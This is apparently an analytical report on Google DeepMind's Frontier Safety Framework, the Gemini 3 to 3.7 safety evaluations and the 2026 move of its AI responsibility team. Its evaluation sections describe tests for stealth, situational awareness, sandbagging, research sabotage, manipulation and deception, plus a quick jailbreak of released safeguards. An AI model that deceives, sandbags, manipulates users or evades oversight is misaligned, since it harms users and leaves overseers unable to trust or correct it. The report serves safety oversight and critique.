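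The CCL concerns uplift, but these challenges measured whether the model could carry out an attack alone. A skilled criminal could do the one stage the model can't and leave the rest to it. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined jobs, such as basic reverse engineering, but did less well on hard tasks. Those findings are consistent with Google's conclusion, but they don't show how much a person and the model could do together.

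### Harmful manipulation

The manipulation CCL concerns a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale. Google ran an experiment with 610 people in the UK, comparing 421 who talked to a chatbot with 189 who read flashcards of common arguments on the same topic. Google told the chatbot to persuade people of a particular position and described manipulative techniques it could use. Participants rated their opinion on the topic before and after, and Google also measured whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

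Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said the results did not come near the alert threshold. It also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it had not been told to persuade, but gave no figures.

Google reported the chatbot's effectiveness as an odds ratio, which reached about 3.6 for changes of belief. Mowshowitz objected that this figure means little unless readers know how many people changed their minds after reading the flashcards. An odds ratio of 3.6 could mean an increase from 1% with the flashcards to about 3.5% with the chatbot, or from 50% to 78%. The objection is correct, and publishing the underlying percentages would not have helped anyone manipulate people. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the chatbot was both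 told to persuade and given a set of manipulative techniques, so the experiment could not show what the techniques added.

### Machine learning research and misalignment

Google set two CCLs for AI research. A model reaches one if it can fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. It reaches the other if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

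To measure progress towards both, Google used RE-Bench, a published set of research tasks that take human engineers several hours. It left out two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access. Gemini 3 Pro attempted each of the other five 24 times, with two hours per attempt. For most tasks, Google estimated the model's best result from 16 attempts, or 32 hours of work. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of the 2.5 models on two tasks and matched them on the rest. Google said the total score was still well below the alert threshold.

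The misalignment tests covered two abilities a model would need to undermine human control. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own setting. In one test, a limit on output length makes the task impossible until the model notices it and edits its own settings file. Stealth is the ability to avoid oversight. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can score higher by breaking rules when it is unlikely to be caught. An earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

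Google also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to seem harmless. Sandbagging could undermine every other result, because a model that hides its knowledge of chemistry looks just like one that has none. Automated checks covered all test areas, but staff read transcripts by hand only for AI research and misalignment. Google found no sandbagging, but the model sometimes recognised that its surroundings were artificial, and it wrote "My trust in reality is fading" in one training run.

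Most of this evidence comes from the model's written reasoning. Using two published measures, Google found that 99.98% of the transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. Readable reasoning can still omit what led to an answer, so these figures make hidden sandbagging less likely but don't rule it out.

### Who tested the models from outside

Google used outside testers in every area but did not name them in the framework report. In its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google said it had given early access to bodies including the AI Security Institute, a UK government organisation, and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three companies in December but did not say what each had tested.

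The outside groups chose their own methods. Their findings are listed below.

| Area | What the outside testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Red teaming based on scenarios | Saved time for trained users; little help to others, and sometimes a hindrance |
| Radiological and nuclear | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four levels |
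| Manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on extremism and harm to democracy | A low rate of overtly harmful answers |
| AI research | Tests of whether the model could sabotage research | More able than earlier Geminis, but unreliable at complex sabotage |
| Misalignment | Tests of deception and scheming | A substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances |

Google's own experts agreed that deception by the model could occasionally affect real users, but thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was so poor at stealth and situational awareness.

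All of these groups tested an earlier version of the model. Google did not say how long they had to test it, whether they could switch off the safeguards, or whether they were free to publish. Google's staff then compared the outside findings with their own and reported that the two agreed. Readers cannot check this without the testers' reports.

### February 2026: Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro

In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3's Deep Think mode without publishing safety results. Mowshowitz describes the dispute that followed in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin criticized the release and warned that letting companies escape scrutiny by disclosing nothing would create a bad incentive. Google replied that the framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had done extra testing and would share the results soon.

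Google's reading of its own rule is hard to accept. Version 3.0 called for another assessment when a later version of a model showed meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, had risen from 45.1% in November to 84.6%. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics were missing a larger problem. In his view, users can already get more out of a model by spending more on computing time, so developers should test each model with a large budget from the start. A new mode that uses more computing time, like Deep Think, would then be less likely to show capabilities that the developer hadn't expected.

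The upgraded mode turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released soon afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a short table of results from a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode.

| Area | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally actionable; below the alert threshold | Can be highly accurate and actionable, but incomplete at critical stages; below the alert threshold |
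| Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges, none of 13 full attacks; above the alert threshold | Stronger, but no scores given; above the alert threshold |
| Manipulation, highest odds ratio | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| RE-Bench (human solution = 1) | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 challenges solved | Near-perfect on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently |

The change of wording on CBRN suggests that the model had moved closer to the threshold, but Google gave no numbers for how much closer. In cybersecurity, Google tested the model with and without Deep Think and found that the extra computing time did not make the model more capable. Deep Think did considerably worse once Google accounted for its cost. This partly answers Brown's concern, but only for cybersecurity.

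### May and July 2026: the Flash models rely on earlier results

Flash models are the faster, cheaper members of the Gemini family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, published in December 2025, says that because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, it was unlikely to reach a CCL that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached. Google DeepMind therefore relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results.

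Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) made a similar argument. Gemini 3.5 Flash excelled at coding and at working as an agent, so Google could not simply call it less capable. Google said instead that the model had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to the framework compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ran additional tests only in cybersecurity, where earlier models had reached the alert threshold, and found that the model was below the CCL.

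Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeated this reasoning in July, describing Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's "most generally capable model". Benchmark results in the same document make that description questionable. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, it scored 63.9%, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

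Neither benchmark measures help with weapons, so Google could still have been right about CBRN. But skill at machine learning engineering is directly relevant to the CCLs for AI research, and Google reported no new RE-Bench score. Google also gave no results for the lower thresholds it had added to the framework in April.

Google strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards on Gemini 3.6 Flash against attempts to get around them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), which covers a smaller model released the same month, again relies on the Gemini 3.1 Pro results and mentions no extra cyber tests.

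### What a reader can check

In late July 2026, the only full safety report Google DeepMind listed on its framework page was for Gemini 3 Pro. For that model, a reader can see the definition of each CCL, the types of test, some scores, and how many attempts the model had at the cyber challenges. Researchers can also run public benchmarks such as RE-Bench and LAB-Bench, although the safeguards on the released model may lower its scores on biology questions.

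Outside readers cannot check how close a model came to an alert threshold, because Google did not publish the thresholds as scores. On RE-Bench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 27% above the human reference solution and still below the threshold. If the threshold was 1.3, on a scale where the reference solution scores 1, the next model would probably cross it, while a threshold of 3 would leave plenty of room.

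Google did not publish the average red-teaming score for Gemini 3 Pro, the number of experts, or how often they disagreed. It had given the number of experts for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. There is good reason to keep some CBRN material secret, because detailed scenarios could help an attacker, but that reason does not apply to these figures.

How well the safeguards work is just as hard to judge, because Google said that internal and external red teams continually tested them but gave no success rates. Mowshowitz noted that a well-known jailbreaker got past them almost immediately, as happens with every major release. Google's case for releasing Gemini 3 Pro therefore depended mainly on its finding that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

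Google also did not say which teams had run the tests or who had approved the launch, beyond referring to its "internal decision making processes". This makes the report hard to use as a baseline for judging what changed when the AI responsibility team moved.

### August 2026: a Flash model reaches the CBRN alert threshold

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, three weeks after its previous Flash update. According to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026), the company had still not delivered Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model it had promised. This time, Google published a full table of new results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) instead of relying on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results.

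The model reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL, which neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had done. Some expert red teamers obtained accurate and actionable information covering every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google still ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CCL itself, because average red-teaming scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

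The need for steering is a good reason to think that a novice would get less help than the experts did. The modest average is less reassuring, because it could include a few complete successes. At launch, Google DeepMind said it would publish a full framework report "shortly", and it later added a link to one. People could use the model before they could read the full evidence behind the decision to release it.

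## April 2026: the thresholds and the five-step process now in the framework

Google published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026, four months before reports that its AI responsibility team would move. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower tier of thresholds and recommends stronger security for dangerous models. It also divides the company's process into five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance.

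Version 3.1 still appears to be in force. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) found that it was the newest edition Google DeepMind listed on 23 September. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still had separate CBRN assessments for the two tiers. Google says it will review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

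### The CBRN thresholds

Three of the five critical capability levels (CCLs) cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the other two cover AI research. Version 3.1 added two tracked capability levels (TCLs), one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. TCLs mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. Flynn and colleagues wrote in a short note on the day of publication that the purpose was to spot and evaluate "less extreme risks sooner".

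The practical difference between the two CBRN definitions is the size of the harm. Both apply to a model that "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", compared with a world without generative AI. The model reaches the CCL if the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the TCL if the result is "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm".

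Google does not say where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. If a model helped someone release a toxic gas that killed five people and injured 60, a reader of the framework could not tell whether the harm was significant or severe. The change from "expected harm" to "material risk" adds a smaller uncertainty, because "material risk" could mean any probability high enough to matter.

A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, made the same criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and asked Google to explain the distinction in future versions. The researcher still thought the TCLs were a real improvement, because earlier versions had tied most safeguards to severe harm. The lower tier requires Google to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes severe, and the researcher suggested that other companies consider doing the same.

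The GovAI researcher was more critical of the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The researcher called this vague, noted that Google had not said which tests it would use to decide, and thought it was arguably the most important TCL to get right. One strength of the wording is that Google should treat the TCL as reached if the tests are inconclusive.

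Version 3.1 keeps the alert thresholds, which Google can base on test results, expert opinion or other evidence. An alert threshold only signals that a model may soon reach a CCL, while a TCL marks a danger that deserves attention in itself.

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL in August, but Google DeepMind said it had not reached the CBRN TCL, which a model should presumably pass first. The company said that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete "priority harm journeys", although some red teamers had obtained usable help with every stage of both scenarios. Google does not explain this apparent conflict in the model card. It may have used different scenarios for the two levels, or set the alert threshold very cautiously.

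### Identifying the risks and testing for them

In the first step, risk identification, Google looks for ways its models could cause significant or severe harm. It considers what a model can do, how the model tends to behave and what tools the model can use, and draws on in-house specialists and outside research. So far Google has identified four areas: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment. It then develops specific scenarios and thresholds for each area.

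The second step is to assess inherent risk, the risk a model poses without suitable safeguards. Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The most direct evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which test the model on the scenarios from the first step and measure how close it is to each threshold. Google can also use outside tests and what it has learned from monitoring released models.

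Google worries less about elicitation for AI research because it doubts that anyone else would put in much more effort than it does. It can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work.

Google applies a different rule to later versions of a model. It treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. After a round of post-training (the later stage of training, which refines a model's skills and behaviour), Google checks for a material change in capability. It looks at the version's origins, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations.

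Under version 3.1 of the framework, a later version of a model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Version 3.0 had only the first condition, so Google's failure to publish a new assessment for the February upgrade to Deep Think was hard to defend. Under version 3.1, Google could agree that a model had become much better at abstract reasoning and still decide that the gain did not affect severe risks.

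The second condition saves effort, since a model that has improved only at translating poetry doesn't need a new round of weapons tests. But the condition is partly circular, because one of Google's examples of a material increase is a version that reaches a CCL its predecessor had not reached, and Google finds that out through the full assessment. The lighter tests would reduce this problem, but the framework says only that Google "may" run them.

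General benchmarks could also miss a narrow change. If engineers trained a version of Gemini further on chemistry, its general scores might barely move while its knowledge of toxic compounds grew. In 2025, Fortune reported a related warning from Kevin Bankston, the critic of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. He said that versions tailored for work such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

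Google now releases updates so often that this rule may matter more than the one for new models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026, the last three within about six weeks.

Google can also skip the full assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. Someone with authority must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. For a CCL, that decision includes a safety case. The exemption is useful because outside experts often need a model before Google has finished assessing it. But Google sets no maximum number of testers, so how widely the exemption applies depends on what Google considers small.

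### Safeguards and Security Level 2+

The third step is mitigation. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, but if Google considers the risks acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it can move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low. But Google does not publish its alert thresholds as scores, so outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a badly set threshold or weakened a sound one.

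Google divides safeguards into security mitigations, which protect the model's weights from theft or tampering, and deployment mitigations, which make a released model harder to misuse. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, closing accounts, checking users' identities and paying people who report flaws.

For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, Google now recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This takes the second of RAND's five security levels, which Google had recommended before, and adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced groups that don't work for a government. The extra measures may include:

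- staff dedicated to insider risk, with background checks and identity checks for people who have sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- isolated environments for processing untrusted material;
- simulated attacks by skilled adversaries, and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour.

For CBRN, Google recommends security below RAND's level 3 for much the same reason as in version 2.0, that the likely attackers would struggle to steal the weights. But attackers need not steal the weights themselves, because a skilled criminal group could steal them and then sell or publish them. Level 2+ addresses part of that danger, and the GovAI researcher welcomed it at a time when AI companies increasingly recognise insider threats as serious. For the two AI research CCLs, Google recommends levels 3 and 4.

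These levels are recommended goals, and Google can choose the measures to meet them. It can accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for instance because similar models have the same protection. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

### Residual risk, safety cases and the decision to release

In the fourth step, Google assesses residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A model that has reached the CBRN TCL needs this assessment before external release. A model that has reached a CCL also needs a safety case.

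For CBRN, cyber and manipulation, these requirements apply only to releases outside Google. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop employees from misusing a model. For the AI research CCLs, Google also requires a safety case before high-risk internal use, such as using a model to build security systems or automate AI research. Version 3.0 applied this rule to large-scale internal use, so the new wording adds small but dangerous projects and could exclude large ones that Google considers harmless.

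The fifth step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If a model has reached no TCL or CCL, Google considers the model acceptable for the risks the framework covers. If a model has reached one of the misuse thresholds, both its residual risk and the security of its weights must be acceptable before release. An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

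Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Checks by people outside the company are more useful the more a decision depends on judgement. The GovAI researcher found little provision for such checks, because Google promises to involve outsiders only as needed and doesn't say when, how or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

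### One imagined model, two results

Suppose Google trains a new frontier model called Juniper. Its specialists choose one chemical and one biological scenario, and red teamers grade Juniper's help from 0 to 100. Google sets the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL at an average of 50. (These numbers are invented.)

In the first version of the story, Juniper averages 25, and no red teamer gets useful help with a whole scenario. Google's experts conclude that Juniper is below the CBRN TCL, and it is also below every threshold in the other areas. Google can release the model without a residual risk assessment or a safety case, although the company would probably still include some safeguards, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro.

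Two months later, engineers finish another round of post-training. Juniper's coding scores have risen sharply, so Google runs a few light CBRN and cyber tests and finds little change. It decides that its reasons for accepting the risk still hold and releases the new version without another full assessment.

In the second version, Juniper averages 75, and most red teamers get usable help at every stage. The score is above the alert threshold, so Google looks more closely and concludes that Juniper has reached the CBRN CCL. Google's employees can keep training and using the model. Google now has to protect the weights at Security Level 2+, or decide that the existing security is adequate, and it cannot make Juniper generally available until it has reviewed the safeguards.

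Engineers build the safeguards and red teamers attack them. Suppose the safeguards block 98% of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If Google closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 6%. But the attacker could open more accounts, so the safety case would also have to explain how Google checks identities and detects people who come back.

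If the reviewers accept the safety case, Google can release Juniper. Google can update the case as it learns from incidents, and any material change goes back to the reviewers. If they reject the case, Google cannot release Juniper, but it can improve the safeguards and try again. The framework does not require Google to stop training Juniper in the meantime. If Google concluded that Juniper posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it would "aim" to share relevant information with governments.

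The table adds the two results that fall between these.

| CBRN result | What Google does | Safety case needed? | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below every threshold | Accepts the risk | No | None specified |
| At the CCL alert threshold, with no TCL or CCL reached | Checks how close the model is to the CCL and makes a response plan | No | None specified |
| At the TCL | Builds safeguards and reviews residual risk before external release | No | None specified, but security must be adequate |
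| At the CCL | Builds safeguards and reviews residual risk before external release | Yes | Level 2+ |

### The comparison with rivals' models

Version 3.1 still lets Google consider rivals' public models when it judges a model's residual risk of misuse. Google gives the example of a rival model that has reached the same threshold and has less effective safeguards. The company can apply similar reasoning to security and recommend less protection for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

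The argument for this clause is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and a poorly guarded model from another company would already help all of them. Releasing a better-guarded Gemini would give them little they didn't have, while withholding it would deprive many honest users of a useful tool and might send some of those users to the less careful company. Google also argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

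The framework limits the clause in two ways. Google cannot use a rival's model to argue that Gemini is below a CCL. It would still have to write the safety case, where the comparison would be open to review. Google also does not list the clause among the factors for residual risk in AI research and misalignment. This makes sense, because a model that undermines Google's control over its own systems is no safer when a competitor has a similar one.

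The main argument against the clause is that several companies can use it at once. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk because the other two models are available. But the public faces the combined risk from all three, and no company has a reason to improve first. Google's example avoids this because the rival's safeguards are worse than Google's, but Google does not make better safeguards a condition of using the clause.

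The comparison can also go out of date. A rival might fix its safeguards or withdraw its model a month after Google's release, leaving Gemini as the easier source of help. Google says it may update its assessments after release, but does not commit to doing so when a rival's model changes. Google could still strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recover stolen weights, so the clause is much harder to justify as a reason for weaker security than for weaker safeguards.

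Two similar models may also be more useful to an attacker than one. An attacker without the expertise to spot a mistake could compare the models' answers, and one whose account had been closed by one company could switch to the other's model. Google would therefore need to show that an attacker would gain little from having Gemini as well, which is harder than showing that a rival's model is just as capable. It would also need good evidence about the rival's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and companies publish only some of that evidence.

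## August 2026: the AI responsibility team is moved to global affairs

The transfer of the AI responsibility team became public about three weeks after Google DeepMind changed its leader. Google itself announced the change of leader, but nearly everything known about the transfer comes from one article in The Wall Street Journal, which other outlets summarised.

### 5 August: Hassabis steps aside

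On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would become a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's tools for developers. Hassabis would advise him and keep running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Neither message mentioned the AI responsibility team or said who would oversee safety testing.

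Google did not appoint another chief executive for the laboratory. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the laboratory's major decisions (Cai, 2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). It is unclear whether those decisions include accepting a model's remaining risk, because the framework leaves that to a governance function that Google does not identify.

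Less changed for the people building Gemini, who kept the leader they already had. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier, and two said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. Nolan (2026) likewise reported that the announcement formalised his shift away from day-to-day management. The AI responsibility team was about to leave the unit that Kavukcuoglu now ran.

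Google was under pressure to release better models at the time. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and still had not released it by early August. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of the laboratory's employees that they needed to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources. Kavukcuoglu said on 5 August that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", in a statement carried by Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He also said the laboratory must operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

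Cai linked the reorganisation to Google's effort to regain the lead in AI models. That is not evidence that Google moved the testers to speed up releases, and the published accounts of the transfer do not report such a motive. But the testers' independence matters more when a company has missed its deadlines, because it then has more reason to resent a test result that delays a launch.

Many of the laboratory's staff were already worried that it was losing its independence from the rest of Google. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three DeepMind engineers who saw the leadership change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said the laboratory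 would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, though that offered little to the AI responsibility team, which was about to leave the laboratory.

### 6 August: staff learn that some teams will leave the laboratory

The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole laboratory that several nontechnical teams would move out of Google DeepMind and into Google's corporate reporting structure, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Three people with direct knowledge of the meeting said the leaders also told staff that day-to-day work in the laboratory would stay the same. Reuters did not name the teams, and Google declined to answer its questions about structural changes.

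The AI responsibility team may have been one of the "nontechnical" teams in the Reuters report. It moved in the same direction a few weeks later, and Blueprint for Free Speech describes its transfer as part of a broader integration of the laboratory with the rest of the company. But "nontechnical" is an odd description of a team that ran CBRN tests. Google's leaders may have used the word for everyone who did not build models, or they may have meant other teams, such as communications or policy staff. The Reuters report therefore supports the general pattern in the Journal's story but does not confirm that this team was moving.

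Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash a week after the meeting and about three weeks before the AI responsibility team was transferred. The laboratory's new leader was already in charge.

### Late August: the Journal reports the transfer

Google planned to move roughly 90 people to global affairs. The Journal's story about the move appeared in the last week of August. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech adds that the newspaper had also seen discussions on an internal message board. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September and describes it as part of a wider reorganisation.

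These articles mostly repeat the Journal's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence. But the Journal had strong evidence of the decision itself, because an internal email announced the transfer and Google defended the decision when the newspaper asked about it.

Some of Google DeepMind's safety researchers were staying, although the DIGITIMES headline, which refers to Google's "AI safety team", could give the impression that all of them were leaving. Both Drecksler and Blueprint for Free Speech mention research groups that would stay. The most specific account of who stayed is an unsigned summary from Daily News, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, which lists safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security. That fits what Google has published about its other safety groups. The AGI Safety and Alignment team was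 probably among those that stayed.

Daily News also reports that the transferred team would keep its access to the laboratory's computing resources. This is one of the least certain details of the move, because the summary cites no source for it and the other accounts do not mention it. The access matters because the tests can use a lot of computing time. Gemini 3 Pro made 900 attempts at the 12 hard cyber challenges alone, and a team with less computing time would have to run fewer attempts or test fewer versions.

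Even if the detail is correct, access to computers is not the same as access to unfinished models or the people training them. A chemist might have plenty of computing time and still not know that the developers had produced a stronger version the week before.

### The division that receives the team

Kent Walker, a lawyer, has led the division in recent years as Google's president of global affairs. The transfer moves the testers from an organisation led by AI researchers to one that mainly deals with lawmakers, regulators and the public.

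Global affairs has been responsible for internal controls as well as lobbying. In early 2024, its office of compliance and integrity included a small group called the Responsible Innovation team, according to a news report carried by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. The team checked whether internal projects followed Google's AI principles, the company's published rules for developing and using AI.

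By early 2024, the Responsible Innovation team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to four people familiar with the changes. A Google spokesperson said that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Google has therefore placed internal AI reviewers in global affairs before, but this case is weak evidence of how the AI responsibility team will fare, because the earlier team was small and judged projects against written principles, while the AI responsibility team has about 90 people and runs tests on the models themselves.

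### The staff's objections

Some members of the AI responsibility team objected to the transfer. The Journal found evidence of their objections on the message board, and Drecksler's summary says staff also raised their concerns with managers. They made three related complaints.

They feared that the move would reduce the independence of their research. In global affairs, the same division would measure the risks of Google's models and argue Google's case to governments. (The team was not independent of Google before the move either, because it belonged to the laboratory whose models it tested.)

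The staff also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which could make it harder to ask the right research questions. For example, if the developers give a model a new tool that searches chemical databases and plans experiments, testers who learn of it only at launch may have tested the model without it. Hearing about the tool early would let them design questions that use it.

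Finally, they worried that they would become worse at spotting threats. DIGITIMES mentions cybersecurity threats in new models, while the other summaries refer to threats or risks in general. The team may therefore have done some cyber work alongside its CBRN testing, but a single phrase in a summary is weak evidence for that.

Some members asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. These requests are stronger evidence of concern than complaints on a message board, because the people who made them were willing to change jobs to avoid the move. But none of the summaries includes the number of requests. If three people asked, most of the team may have accepted the change or even welcomed it, while 30 requests would mean that a third of the team wanted to stay in Google DeepMind.

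The reason for the refusals is also unknown. One ordinary explanation is that the tests depend on a few specialists, and the team could not have continued its work in global affairs if many of them had stayed in the laboratory. In that case, the refusals would have protected the testing programme in the short term, but they could harm it later if unhappy specialists resign. Daily News reports that the transfer had already raised fears of departures. The laboratory had lost several well-known researchers that summer, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic.

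### Why some staff may have distrusted corporate Google

Google had been in a dispute with many of its employees for months before the transfer. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, who had worked on the laboratory's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and gave the deal as his reason.

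A group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May. Nolan traces the campaign to February 2025, when Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.

The summaries of the Journal's article do not connect these disputes with the AI responsibility team, and nobody has reported how many of its members signed the letter or joined the campaign. The disputes still help to explain the reaction, because staff who had seen Google rewrite its AI principles had reason to doubt that an assurance from the company would last. That history could also have led some of them to read too much into an ordinary reorganisation. Google had moved its responsibility teams several times since 2023, in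 more than one direction.

### Google's reply

Google denied that the transfer would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal in a statement that many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

There is a reasonable case for the move. Responsibility staff had worked in several parts of Google, and people in different divisions can easily duplicate one another's tests or fail to pass on a warning. Gemini also runs in Search, the Gemini app and Google's cloud services, so a company-wide team might notice a risk that a team inside the laboratory would miss.

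But the staff were worried about their distance from the people building Gemini. Google replied that they would be closer to other responsibility teams, which could be true even if they were also farther from Gemini's developers. In the part of the statement that Blueprint for Free Speech quotes, Google also did not say how it would protect the team's independence, why it had refused the transfer requests, or whether the team would have the same access to unfinished models as before.

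### Whether the transfer went ahead

The August articles all appeared before the transfer was due, so they describe a plan. Google confirmed in a statement that it was bringing responsibility teams together, and Reuters had independently learned that other parts of the company were absorbing teams from the laboratory. The Journal is the only source for the size of the team, the objections and the refused requests.

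The team had probably moved to global affairs by the time Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October. Google does not appear to have announced that the transfer was complete, and no news organisation seems to have confirmed that it happened on schedule. But companies rarely cancel a reorganisation a week after announcing it to the people involved, and nobody has reported that Google did.

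## What the move changes in reporting lines, model access and the team's role in the framework

Journalists reported in August which division the AI responsibility team would join. How the team's work would change is less clear, because Google does not appear to have said publicly who would manage it, what access it would have to unfinished models or what part it would play in approving releases.

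### Who the testers answer to

While the team was in Google DeepMind, the people who built Gemini and the people who tested it for weapons risks worked under the same leader, Hassabis until 5 August 2026 and then Kavukcuoglu for about a month. Now that the team is in global affairs, the testers and Gemini's developers probably share no manager below Pichai, Google's chief executive.

| | Until 5 August | From 5 August to the transfer | After the transfer |
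|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' division | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |
| Head of that division | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Probably Kent Walker |
| Lowest known manager over both testers and developers | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Pichai |

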